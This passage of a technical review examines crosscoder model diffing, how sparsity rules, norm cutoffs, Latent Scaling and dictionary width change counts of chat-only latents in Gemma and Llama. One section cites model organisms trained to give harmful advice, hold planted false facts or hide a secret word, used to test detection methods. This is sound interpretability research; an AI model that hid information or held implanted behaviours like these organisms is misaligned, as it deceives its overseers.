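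BatchTopK could crowd out latents that chat tuning really produced, which would make 134 too low, just as 3,176 is too high. Minder and colleagues tested this with a variant that gives each model its own budget of $k$ and ranks latents separately for each model, by activation times that model's decoder norm. In the chat model's ranking, the chat latent now ranks higher, with a score of 1.0 against 0.6.

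As they expected, the variant produced more chat-only latents. But the additional ones showed more decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents (chat-only latents that also pass the Latent Scaling tests) did not rise. This is probably because each model has a separate budget. A shared latent takes one place in each budget, and so does a split pair, so splitting carries no extra penalty, just as under L1. The variant therefore removes both the bias toward shared latents and the protection against decoupling.

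Minder and colleagues also tried ranking latents by a single norm over both decoder directions. This reduces the advantage of a shared latent with equal norms from a factor of 2 to about 1.4, but it didn't produce more chat-specific latents than the standard rule either.

These experiments make it less likely that a different ranking would reveal hundreds of missing chat features in Gemma, but they don't rule it out. Every variant had limited width and a fixed $k$, and a feature that none of the dictionaries learned would be missing from every variant.

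*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* provides independent evidence of the bias from a test on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models. Every type of BatchTopK crosscoder in the test learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. A run that stops early would therefore tend to undercount the exclusive concepts.

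*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* also trained a standard BatchTopK crosscoder on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. For the 500 latents that lean furthest toward Qwen, Llama's median share of the two models' summed norms is 0.1726. Minder's cutoff corresponds to a share of 0.167, so fewer than 250 of these latents would count as exclusive to Qwen, which seems very few for two models with separate training histories.

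L1 crosscoders also favor shared latents to some extent when dictionary space is limited. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared latent incurs twice the penalty but also reduces error in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large. An L1 crosscoder can therefore miss weak chat features while also misrepresenting shared features as chat-only, so its count combines errors in both directions.

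### Changing the strength of the penalty

Raising an L1 crosscoder's penalty weight should shrink more base directions to zero, which increases the chat-only count. But it should also shrink chat directions and eliminate some latents entirely, which reduces the count. The latent in the constructed case counts as chat-only from $\lambda = 0.25$ until it disappears at $\lambda = 2$. A real dictionary contains thousands of latents that become chat-only or disappear at different weights, so the count could rise, fall, or do first one and then the other as the weight increases.

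No published run shows which of these happens. Minder and colleagues raised the sparsity weight slightly for the second training pass of their Gemma crosscoder, but they report the number of chat-only latents only after that pass. Even with a count from before it, the difference would be hard to interpret, because the second pass also gave the crosscoder more training.

Penalty weights don't carry over from one model pair to another. Minder and colleagues needed a weight of 0.041 to reach an L0 of 101 in Gemma, while 0.036 gave an L0 of 110 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.021 gave 201 in Llama 3.1 8B. If a paper reports only the weight, readers learn very little about how sparse the dictionary is.

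A similar problem came up with a variant that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designed to make exclusive latents easier to interpret. They gave about 10,000 of 250,000 latents identical decoder directions for both models, and applied only 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal penalty to them. These shared latents absorb much of what the two models have in common. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, applied the idea to two small language models they had trained separately. One was an ordinary model and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks.

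Chaudhari and colleagues' crosscoder had too many active latents and reconstructed the activations poorly with a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2, so they needed a ratio of about 0.7. They suspect that the earlier value suits a model and its fine-tuned version, whose activations are much more alike. Their work shows that the ratio needs retuning, but they report counts for just one final setting, so it doesn't show how the number of exclusive latents changes with the ratio.

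For BatchTopK, the closest thing to a test of sparsity strength comes from *Delta-Crosscoder*, which trained standard crosscoders with $k = 200$ and $k = 400$ as baselines for its own method. It used ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a narrow behavior, rather than base and chat pairs. Six gave harmful advice after training on bad examples, two had learned false facts, one hid a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

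A method succeeded on an organism if it found a latent whose direction changed the model's behavior in the expected way when added or subtracted, and whose most strongly activating texts fit that behavior. The standard crosscoder with $k = 200$ succeeded on the three Qwen models that gave harmful advice, the model with the secret word and the model with the liking for cats. With $k = 400$ it succeeded on the same models except the one with the liking for cats. The variant with designated shared latents succeeded on six of the ten organisms.

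Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that aren't designated as shared, gives them a separate, smaller budget, and trains them to predict the difference between the two models' activations. Delta-Crosscoder attributes the standard crosscoder's failures to a bias toward shared latents: a narrow behavior is rare and contributes little to the reconstruction, so common shared features take nearly all $k$ places. Doubling $k$ alone evidently didn't solve this problem.

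The difference between the two values of $k$ is weak evidence. It depends on one organism, and the paper reports no repeats with other seeds. The paper is also inconsistent about the result, since the comparison lists five successes for $k = 200$ but a later discussion gives four out of ten for both settings.

The same experiments clearly show that $k$ can change how much of the dictionary is in use. The next table gives the share of dead latents and the explained variance for the eight organisms with published figures.

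| Organism in *Delta-Crosscoder* | Width | Dead, $k$ = 200 | Dead, $k$ = 400 | Variance explained, $k$ = 200 | Variance explained, $k$ = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extreme sports advice | 20,480 | 16.1% | 33.5% | 79.3% | 81.6% |
| Llama, risky financial advice | 20,480 | 14.2% | 30.8% | 79.3% | 81.6% |
| Llama, bad medical advice | 20,480 | 15.4% | 30.4% | 79.3% | 81.6% |
| Qwen, extreme sports advice | 17,920 | 13.0% | 64.3% | 79.7% | 80.1% |
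| Qwen, liking for cats | 17,920 | 8.3% | 57.8% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| Gemma, secret word | 17,920 | 20.4% | 12.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama, false baking facts | 10,240 | 57.1% | 54.0% | 69.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama, false abortion-vote facts | 10,240 | 56.8% | 53.6% | 69.5% | 77.7% |

For the model with the liking for cats, doubling $k$ cut the number of live latents from 16,425 to 7,553. This is surprising because a larger $k$ allows more latents to be active, and in Gemma the share of dead latents did fall. Whatever the cause, a larger $k$ can leave a researcher with far fewer live latents, and the explained variance wouldn't reveal the loss, since it rose in all eight cases.

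### When L0 is too low or too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a right value and that a dictionary trained at the wrong one learns latents that mix several features. Researchers often treat the choice as a matter of preference, with a lower L0 giving a simpler description and a higher one a more accurate reconstruction. The paper's experiments use sparse autoencoders on single models, but the argument is also relevant to crosscoders.

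One experiment uses artificial activations built from five features, two of which are active on average. One feature tends to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2, which matches that average, learns all five features correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each include a component of that feature, even when training starts from the correct solution. If that feature instead tends to be absent when the others occur, the component is negative.

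Training produces these mixtures because they reconstruct activations better than the correct features do. In a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso restricted L0 to 5. The trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary containing the 50 correct features had an error of 4.88. So a high explained variance at low L0 doesn't show that the latents are right. Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but it left many latents correct, while setting it too low affected all of them.

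For real models, where nobody knows the true features, they used two indicators. The first is the average similarity between decoder directions, which rises when many latents contain pieces of the same features. The second is how well a few latents classify text in more than 100 tasks. In both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the two indicators pointed to an L0 of about 200, including at layer 12 of Gemma, next to the layer that the crosscoders use.

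Minder's crosscoders for those two models have an L0 of only 100 to 110, and Kissane's for Gemma has an L0 of 81. These crosscoders may be too sparse. A crosscoder has to represent everything a single-model autoencoder does plus whatever differs between the models, so there is little reason to expect it to need fewer active latents. But the comparison doesn't prove they are too sparse, because the best L0 may depend on width, and the autoencoders had 32,768 latents while Minder's Gemma crosscoders have 73,728. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that the similarity measure is better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding the best one. For one Gemma layer, it was nearly flat over a wide range.

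If an L0 of 100 is too low, it could make the BatchTopK count too small. For example, a latent for a concept that only the chat model has might start with a chat norm of 1.0 and a base norm of 0. If the latent also picks up a piece of a shared concept that often occurs with the chat-only one, that piece enters both decoders because both models have the shared concept. If the piece has length 0.25 and is at right angles to the original direction, the chat norm becomes 1.03 and the base norm 0.25. The score then falls from 1 to 0.88, and the latent drops out of the count.

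Mixing is much less likely to make a shared latent look chat-only. A shared latent with a norm of 1.0 in both models would have to pick up a chat-only piece nearly five times its own length to reach the cutoff. Mixing should therefore remove real chat-only latents far more often than it creates false ones. Nobody seems to have checked this in a crosscoder. It would be worth checking because typical chat-only latents in Minder's BatchTopK dictionary score not far above the 0.9 cutoff, and the highest score among its listed interpretable examples is 0.953.

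The way a run reaches its final L0 also affects which features it learns. In the experiment with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started some autoencoders at the wrong L0 and gradually moved them to the correct value of 11. Those that started at 20 learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 kept many wrong ones. This is reassuring about crosscoders that began with $k$ at 1,000 and lowered it during training, as Minder's did for Llama 3.1 8B. It also suggests that a researcher who wants a higher L0 should train a new crosscoder rather than continue from a sparser one.

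When a penalty sets L0 indirectly, changing its weight may not change L0 much. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained JumpReLU autoencoders, in which each latent has its own activation threshold and a penalty controls how many latents are active. L0 stayed close to the correct value over a wide range of penalty weights. L1 crosscoders may behave differently, but a sweep over $\lambda$ should record each run's L0, because equal steps in $\lambda$ may not produce equal steps in L0.

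No published work appears to report chat-only counts for the same pair of base and chat models at several L0 values with the sparsity rule held fixed. Evidence from single models favors trying a $k$ of 200 as well as 100 in Gemma, but there is no good basis for predicting how much the count of 134 would change.

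## Deciding which latents count as new

After training, researchers have to decide how short a latent's base direction must be, relative to its chat direction, for the latent to count as new. There is no standard cutoff, and the papers use different scales. Minder and colleagues also developed a second test, Latent Scaling, which checks for the latent's chat direction in the base model's activations and has its own thresholds. Depending on the test and threshold, the count of new latents for a single BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma can range from zero to 3,269.

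### Cutoffs on the decoder norms

The published scores depend only on the ratio of the base norm to the chat norm, $r = B_j / C_j$. When the chat direction is the longer one, the relative norm difference simplifies to

$$\Delta_j = 1 - \frac{r}{2}$$

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead use the chat direction's share of the two norms added together, which *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* writes out as a formula:

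$$R_j = \frac{C_j}{B_j + C_j} = \frac{1}{1 + r}$$

Minder's cutoff of 0.9 on the first scale allows $r$ up to 0.2. The Mishra-Sharma cutoff of 0.95 on the second scale requires $r$ below $0.05/0.95$, or about 0.053.

| Rule | Base norm as a fraction of chat norm | Relative norm difference | Chat share of summed norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues, chat-only | at most 1/5 | 0.900 | 0.833 |
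| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, exclusive | below 1/19 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| Kissane and colleagues, upper edge of the shared band | 3/7 | 0.786 | 0.700 |

The 0.95 rule is much stricter than Minder's 0.9 rule, because the longest base direction it allows is only about a quarter as long as the longest one Minder's rule allows.

The choice of cutoff matters a great deal for Gemma. Minder and colleagues list the score and rank of 15 interpretable latents from their BatchTopK crosscoder, and a latent's rank is also the number of latents that would pass a cutoff set at its score. The table gives a few of these values.

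| Cutoff on the relative norm difference | Chat direction is longer by a factor of at least | BatchTopK latents left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 5.0 | 134 |
| 0.907 | 5.4 | 93 |
| 0.917 | 6.0 | 50 |
| 0.925 | 6.7 | 24 |
| 0.945 | 9.1 | 3 |
| 0.974 | 19 | 0 |

The top-ranked latent scores 0.953, so the Mishra-Sharma rule would leave no latents to count. Requiring the chat direction to be six times as long as the base direction, instead of five, would remove more than 60% of the latents. The scores have no gap near 0.9 that would make it a natural cutoff.

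The L1 count is much less sensitive to the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.945 would leave 2,598 of the 3,176 L1 latents, and 0.964 would leave 1,963. The count is stable because the L1 penalty pushes base norms to zero, which moves many scores toward 1 whether or not the base model has the concept, so the stability isn't a reason to prefer the L1 crosscoder.

A stricter cutoff doesn't help find the real chat latents in the L1 crosscoder either. One of its more convincing latents activates when the chat model has to reinterpret or clarify a user's request. This latent does well on Latent Scaling but ranks 3,143rd by norm, so almost any stricter cutoff would drop it. Minder and colleagues also ranked the 100 L1 latents with the least sign of shrinkage by norm and got a very different order.

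Kissane and colleagues report counts of about 225 and 60 in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, but they don't state the cutoff they used. The code in *crosscoder model diff replication* computes the chat share and plots a histogram, but the only boundaries it sets are 0.3 and 0.7, for the shared band, so their cutoff remains unclear.

If they had counted every latent above 0.7 as chat-specific, they should have found more than the 265 that Minder found in the same dictionary with a tighter rule. They found fewer, so their cutoff was probably stricter than Minder's. A difference in how the two teams handled activation rescaling is a less likely explanation, because it would raise one model's count and lower the other's, but Minder's recount was higher for both.

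### How Latent Scaling works

The decoder norms are indirect evidence, since they describe the dictionary and not the base model. Latent Scaling goes back to the activations. Take a latent with activations $f_i$ on tokens $x_i$ and chat direction $\mathbf{d}$. The method looks for the single number $\beta$ that makes $\beta f_i \mathbf{d}$ the best approximation of a model's activations $\mathbf{y}_i$:

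$$\beta = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \|\beta f_i \mathbf{d} - \mathbf{y}_i\|_2^2$$

Expanding the square gives

$$\beta^2 \|\mathbf{d}\|_2^2 \sum_i f_i^2 \;-\; 2\beta \sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{y}_i) \;+\; \sum_i \|\mathbf{y}_i\|_2^2$$

This is a parabola in $\beta$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum directly:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{y}_i)}{\|\mathbf{d}\|_2^2 \sum_i f_i^2}$$

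Minder and colleagues compute this once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's, then divide. The activations $f_i$ and the direction $\mathbf{d}$ are the same both times, so the denominator cancels:

$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}_i)}{\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}_i)}$$

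A value near 0 means the base model has almost nothing along this direction when the latent is active, and a value near 1 means it has about as much as the chat model. The formula doesn't use the latent's base direction, so an L1 penalty that shrinks the base direction can't make a concept the base model already has look new.

Suppose a latent is active on 100 tokens, with an activation of 1 each time and a chat direction of length one. The concept is present in the chat model on 95 of those tokens at strength 1, and in the base model on 30 of them at strength 0.5. Then

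$$\beta^{\text{chat}} = \frac{95 \times 1}{100} = 0.95, \qquad \beta^{\text{base}} = \frac{30 \times 0.5}{100} = 0.15, \qquad \nu = \frac{0.15}{0.95} \approx 0.16$$

In a simple case like this, $\beta$ is the concept's strength times the probability that it is present when the latent is active, so the ratio can't separate frequency from strength. $\nu$ would be 0.16 whether the base model had the concept on 15 tokens at full strength or on all 95 at about a sixth of full strength.

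Tokens with strong activations also count for more. Suppose the latent's activation is 3 on the 30 tokens where the base model has the concept and 1 on the other 70. Suppose also that the chat model's strength equals the activation on its 95 tokens, and the base model's strength is half the activation on its 30. The numerator is now $30 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 135$ and the denominator is $30 \times 3 \times 3 + 65 = 335$, so $\nu$ rises to 0.40, although the base model still has the concept on the same 30 tokens at half the chat model's strength.

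In practice, latents rarely score exactly 0 or 1. Directions overlap in superposition, so a latent specific to the chat model can still pick up a little of another feature in the base model. Because Gemma's chat activations are larger than its base activations, a concept that both models use equally could score somewhat below 1.

### Separating the two L1 faults

A high $\nu$ indicates that the base model has the concept, but it doesn't identify which L1 fault produced the false chat-only latent. Complete Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, while under Latent Decoupling other latents reconstruct it. Minder and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation separately on the error and the reconstruction.

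For the error ratio, $\nu^{\varepsilon}$, the target is what remains of a model's activation after subtracting the contributions of every latent except the one being tested. The subtraction has to exclude the tested latent because otherwise the chat error would no longer contain that latent's contribution, and there would be nothing to compare the base error with. For the reconstruction ratio, $\nu^{r}$, the target is the crosscoder's full reconstruction of each model's activation.

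The table gives the values that these definitions imply in idealized cases with no overlap between features.

| Situation | Error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ | Reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ |
|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks the concept | 0 | 0 |
| The base model has it at 30% strength, and the penalty has cut the base direction to zero | 0.3 | 0 |
| The base model has it at full strength, but other latents reconstruct it | 0 | 1 |
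| An ordinary shared latent | 1 | 1 |

A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Minder and colleagues don't explain why they chose these values or state the resulting totals in the paper's text, but the ranks in their lists of example latents put bounds on the totals.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, a latent with a reconstruction ratio of 0.43 ranks 131st of 134, and one with an error ratio of −0.10 ranks 128th by absolute value. At most three latents can therefore fail the reconstruction test and at most six the error test, so at least 125 pass both. In the L1 crosscoder, a latent with an error ratio of 0.197 ranks 404th, so only about 400 of the 3,176 latents can pass the error test, and some of those will fail the reconstruction test.

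Applying both tests cuts the L1 crosscoder's lead over BatchTopK from a factor of 24 to at most a little over three.

### How many chat-only latents are false

For comparisons across models, Minder and colleagues use a single, looser criterion and call a chat-only latent false if $\nu$ is above 0.6.

| Model pair | Sparsity rule | Chat-only | False | False rate | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
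| Gemma 2 2B | L1 | 3,176 | 2,132 | 67.1% | 1,044 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 134 | 1 | 0.7% | 133 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | L1 | 2,442 | 1,210 | 49.5% | 1,232 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BatchTopK | 97 | 13 | 13.4% | 84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | L1 | 1,844 | 1,071 | 58.1% | 773 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | BatchTopK | 17 | 2 | 11.8% | 15 |

The L1 rate is high for all three pairs. It was even higher in comparisons of models before and after narrower fine-tuning, at 235 of 246 latents for a medical version of Gemma and 58 of 59 for a reasoning model. The BatchTopK crosscoders for those two pairs had no latents above the norm cutoff.

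The BatchTopK rates for Llama are less certain than the one for Gemma. With 17 latents in the 1B crosscoder, one latent more or less changes the rate by six percentage points. For the 8B model, Minder and colleagues estimated the scaling factors on 10 million tokens, compared with 50 million for Gemma. Still, the rates suggest that the norm cutoff alone is less reliable for BatchTopK on Llama than on Gemma.

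The 0.6 threshold is also lenient. A latent with a $\nu$ of 0.55 passes, even though the base model has more than half as much of its direction as the chat model. This is why 1,044 Gemma latents in the L1 crosscoder pass this test, but no more than about 400 pass the stricter pair of tests.

An automated interpretability test gives some independent support for Latent Scaling. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a description of each latent from example texts, and each latent's score measured how well its description distinguished new texts that activate the latent from similar texts that don't. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents with the worst scaling ratios had clearly lower scores. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the scores were about the same at all ratios. Because $\nu$ is calculated without the descriptions, this agreement is good evidence that the ratio identifies artifacts.

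*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* checks exclusivity differently, using a separately trained linear map to carry a latent's direction from one model into the other. The researchers then add the direction to each model's activations as it generates text, and a language model rates how similar the effects are. They tested the 500 latents per model with the most extreme norms in a standard BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama and Qwen. Many got the lowest possible exclusivity score, meaning the direction had the same effect in both models. A good many of those 500 wouldn't pass Minder's cutoff, so the result is only weak evidence about Gemma's 134, but it is another reason not to treat an extreme norm as proof of exclusivity.

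### Moving the threshold

A researcher could also drop the norm cutoff and count every latent whose $\nu$ is below a threshold. Minder and colleagues report such counts at four thresholds.

| Model pair | Sparsity rule | Below 0.2 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.6 | Below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 301 | 979 | 2,035 | 3,269 |
| Gemma 2 2B | L1 | 13 | 201 | 982 | 2,970 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BatchTopK | 382 | 1,263 | 2,073 | 2,848 |
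| Llama 3.1 8B | L1 | 234 | 765 | 1,594 | 2,440 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | BatchTopK | 137 | 517 | 1,109 | 1,990 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | L1 | 24 | 236 | 790 | 1,330 |

The number of new latents depends heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the Gemma BatchTopK count by 11 and the L1 count by 228. BatchTopK yields 23 times as many new latents as L1 at 0.2, but only 10% more at 0.8. Dumas and colleagues use a threshold of 0.3 in their plots, which would give a Gemma BatchTopK count between 301 and 979.

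It is unclear which latents these columns cover. The paper's matching plot for Gemma compares the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm scores. But the BatchTopK column reaches 3,269, so it must draw on a larger pool. The same is true of both Llama pairs, where the BatchTopK column reaches 2,848 against 2,442 chat-only L1 latents in one pair, and 1,990 against 1,844 in the other. The L1 columns never exceed the number of chat-only latents, so they may well cover only those.

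If so, the table draws BatchTopK's counts from a larger pool of latents and overstates its advantage, particularly at the looser thresholds. The counts also don't fully match the false rates. For Llama 3.1 8B, 1,232 L1 latents are not false at 0.6, but the table has 1,594 below that threshold. I would use these columns as a guide to how steeply the count rises, not as exact totals.

Even the strictest BatchTopK count for Gemma, 301, is more than twice the chat-only count of 134. So at least 167 latents must have a chat direction that is nearly absent from the base model but a base direction too long for the norm cutoff.

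This can happen because one test compares the lengths of a latent's two directions, while Latent Scaling only measures along the chat direction. A latent whose two directions are equally long but at right angles counts as shared, yet its $\nu$ can be close to 0. Such latents may be fairly common in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where only 61% of shared latents have a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two directions, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. Whether to call them new is partly a matter of definition, because the base model does something consistent on the same tokens but represents it differently.

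The 134 latents are the ones that pass one particular norm cutoff, so their number isn't an upper limit on what changed in Gemma. Nearly all of them also pass Latent Scaling.

### Whether the new latents affect behavior

A latent could pass every test so far and still be irrelevant to the chat model's behavior. Minder and colleagues tested this by patching, or replacing a model's activations partway through its computation. For each latent in a chosen set $S$, they multiplied its activation by its chat direction and added the result to the base model's activation at layer 13. They then ran the remaining layers of the chat model on the sum.

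They compared the patched model's next-token probabilities $p_S$ with the real chat model's probabilities $p_{\text{chat}}$, using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same:

$$\text{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_{\text{chat}}) = \sum_v p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_{\text{chat}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$. Patching in the unmodified base activation gives the starting gap, and a useful set of latents should reduce it. The test used 512 conversations, with user requests from an existing dataset and replies from the Gemma chat model. Results cover full replies and tokens 2 to 10, where the gap between base and chat is more than three times as large.

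For each crosscoder, they ranked 3,176 latents by norm score and compared the top half with the bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half cut the early-token gap by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the two halves did equally well over full replies, but the bottom half did better on the early tokens. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well on the early tokens as the top half from BatchTopK.

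This is good evidence that Latent Scaling finds latents that matter, and that norm scores in an L1 crosscoder don't. The comparison of norm scores is a bit unfair to L1, though, because its latents span a narrower range of scores. All 3,176 L1 latents score between 0.9 and 1, while the BatchTopK set includes 3,042 latents below 0.9.

The experiment also can't justify a cutoff of 0.9. The top half of the BatchTopK set contains 1,588 latents, nearly 12 times the number of chat-only latents (134), and the paper doesn't report a separate result for the chat-only ones. The experiment supports ranking latents by norm score, but it doesn't show where to set a cutoff.

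About 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Minder and colleagues also used the real chat activations on template tokens and base activations everywhere else, which worked as well as the most chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly better. A set of latents could therefore do well partly because it changes the right tokens, even if the individual concepts aren't quite right.

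Over full replies, the crosscoder's reconstruction error closes about as much of the gap as its reconstruction does, but on tokens 2 to 10 the error closes far less. So the dictionary captures the start of a reply well but misses much of what shapes the rest.

The latents that look new account for a small part of the behavior over longer text. Dumas and colleagues patched in only the crosscoder latents with a $\nu$ below 0.3 or 0.6, and these closed 10% to 20% of the gap. An autoencoder trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations closed 40% to 60% with the same thresholds. It had more latents below those thresholds, but a version with only 2,304 latents in total still closed 37% and 55%.

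### New concepts and old concepts in new contexts

None of these tests can establish that chat tuning created a concept. Latent Scaling only uses tokens on which the latent is active, because every term in its sums is multiplied by $f_i$. Suppose a base model has a direction for refusal and uses it when a character in a story turns down a request. Chat tuning then makes the model use the same direction when a user asks for something harmful. If the crosscoder learns a latent that is active only on harmful requests, the base model's activations on those tokens will have no component along that direction. The latent will get a $\nu$ of 0 and count as chat-specific, even though the base model already had the concept.

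The patching experiment has the same limitation. Adding the latent to the base activations would make the output more chat-like whether the concept was new or reused.

If the base model already uses a chat-only latent's direction in other contexts, some other latent in the dictionary should have a base direction close to that latent's chat direction. Searching for such matches is a partial check for reuse. The search found 109 pairs in the L1 crosscoder but none for BatchTopK's chat-only latents, which is mild evidence against simple reuse in the BatchTopK crosscoder. But it only counted near-identical directions, so it could have missed a concept that chat tuning rotated slightly or one that the dictionary splits among several latents.

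Lindsey and colleagues describe a more direct approach, which is to train an autoencoder on the base model alone, run it on both models, and look for latents active in one but not the other. Since the latents come from the base model, any that the chat model uses in new places must be old concepts. Dumas and colleagues tried a version of this on Gemma, combining a base-model autoencoder with Latent Scaling, and couldn't interpret the latents it selected. They suspect that template tokens may have interfered, that their autoencoder may have been too small or undertrained, or that the two models may be too different for the method to work.

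## Choosing the dictionary width

Every test for newness starts from the latents in the dictionary, and those depend partly on its width. A wider crosscoder has room for rarer features, including ones that only the chat model has. It can also split the same features into more, narrower latents. Either effect can raise the chat-only count, but the extra latents from splitting don't reflect any further difference between the models.

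### Competition for space

When a crosscoder's dictionary is too small for every feature, shared features have an advantage because a latent for one reduces the error in both models. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the training of a single-model autoencoder as an allocation problem. In their simplest case, every feature needs exactly one latent, so a dictionary with $N$ latents does best by covering the $N$ most frequent features. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, for some constant $\alpha$. To see how the advantage of shared features affects the count of new features, we can extend this model to a crosscoder by counting the benefit of each shared feature twice.

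Imagine a pair of models with 9,000 shared features and 1,000 that only the chat model has. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5, and let both groups have the same mix of common and rare features, so that the chat feature ranked $e$ is about as frequent as the shared feature ranked $9e$. A dictionary just wide enough to include that chat feature also includes every shared feature up to rank $s$, where

$$2s^{-1.5} = (9e)^{-1.5}, \qquad s = 2^{2/3} \times 9e \approx 14.3\,e$$

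| Width | Shared latents | Chat-only latents | Chat-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 935 | 65 | 6.5% |
| 5,000 | 4,673 | 327 | 6.5% |
| 9,630 | 9,000 | 630 | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

The count rises from 65 to 1,000 although the models never change. The share stays at about two thirds of its true value until every shared feature has a latent, and the last 370 latents are all chat-only. This pattern depends on the assumption that chat features are as common as shared ones. If even the most common chat features were rare, a narrow dictionary would contain none of them, and the share would rise with width from the start.

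Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used artificial activations to study the effect of limited dictionary width. In one experiment, the two models shared 300 features and 75 more were exclusive to each model, for a total of 450. The crosscoder had 4,096 latents, and exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. In another experiment, the models shared 500 features and 100 more were exclusive to each, for a total of 700, but the crosscoder had only 1,024 latents. The exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones in that experiment.

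Their explanation is that an exclusive latent has to contribute more to reconstruction to justify its place in the dictionary. It can do this by covering several unrelated features of the same model, which makes it active on more tokens and harder to interpret. A narrow dictionary can therefore lower the chat-only count both by leaving out some chat features and by merging others into one latent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes similar merging in single-model autoencoders, called hedging, in which a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features combines correlated features to reduce its error.

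The two experiments differ in width, number of features and proportion of exclusive features. 1,024 latents would have been enough to give each of the 700 features its own, so crowding seems to begin well before a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features to learn.

In real Claude-like models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. They take this as a sign that real crosscoders have too little capacity, and add that even their largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents. Minder and colleagues also found that model-specific latents tend to be active more often in both of their Gemma crosscoders.

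A high activation frequency suggests crowding but doesn't measure it. In Gemma, many of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, which occur in every chat message, so a latent could be frequent without merging anything. Exclusive latents also aren't always more frequent than shared ones. When Chaudhari and colleagues compared a mixture of experts with an ordinary model, latents exclusive to the mixture of experts were active more often than shared ones, but latents exclusive to the ordinary model were active less often.

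### Splitting and combining latents

Some of the extra width goes into splitting latents, such as Gemma's refusal latents, rather than into features that the dictionary had missed. If a wider crosscoder replaced one chat-only latent for harmful requests with three, for weapons, drugs and hacking, all three would pass the norm cutoff. They would also pass Latent Scaling, because the base model lacks their common direction. Neither test can detect splitting, because each is applied to one latent at a time.

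Combining features can have the opposite effect. A wide crosscoder may learn one latent for a chat feature together with a shared topic, just as a wide autoencoder may learn one for "blue square". The shared part lowers the score, as it does when L0 is too low. If the two parts are equally long and at right angles, the latent scores 0.65 and isn't chat-only. The count would fall if combined latents like this replaced the latent for the chat feature alone.

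A lower loss isn't evidence that the added latents are real features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives an example in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower total loss than the best possible dictionary of two.

Continuous features could make the problem much worse. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points around a circle, which is a single feature. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, each covering a shorter arc, and 24 latents described the circle a little better than eight. In a chat model, the response length a user requests might also be a continuous feature. Minder and colleagues found a chat-only latent for it, which a wider dictionary could conceivably divide into many.

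To see how far this could go, Michaud and colleagues let the loss on each feature fall as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found still grows in proportion to width. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows more slowly:

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a dictionary 4.5 times as wide would find only 3.3 times as many features. In one simulation, where a single common feature could absorb latents, 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

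Nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model well enough to tell whether real dictionaries behave like this. When the artificial points also varied in their distance from the center, the autoencoders soon stopped dividing up the feature, and real features may be more like these points.

### Which latents in a wider dictionary are novel

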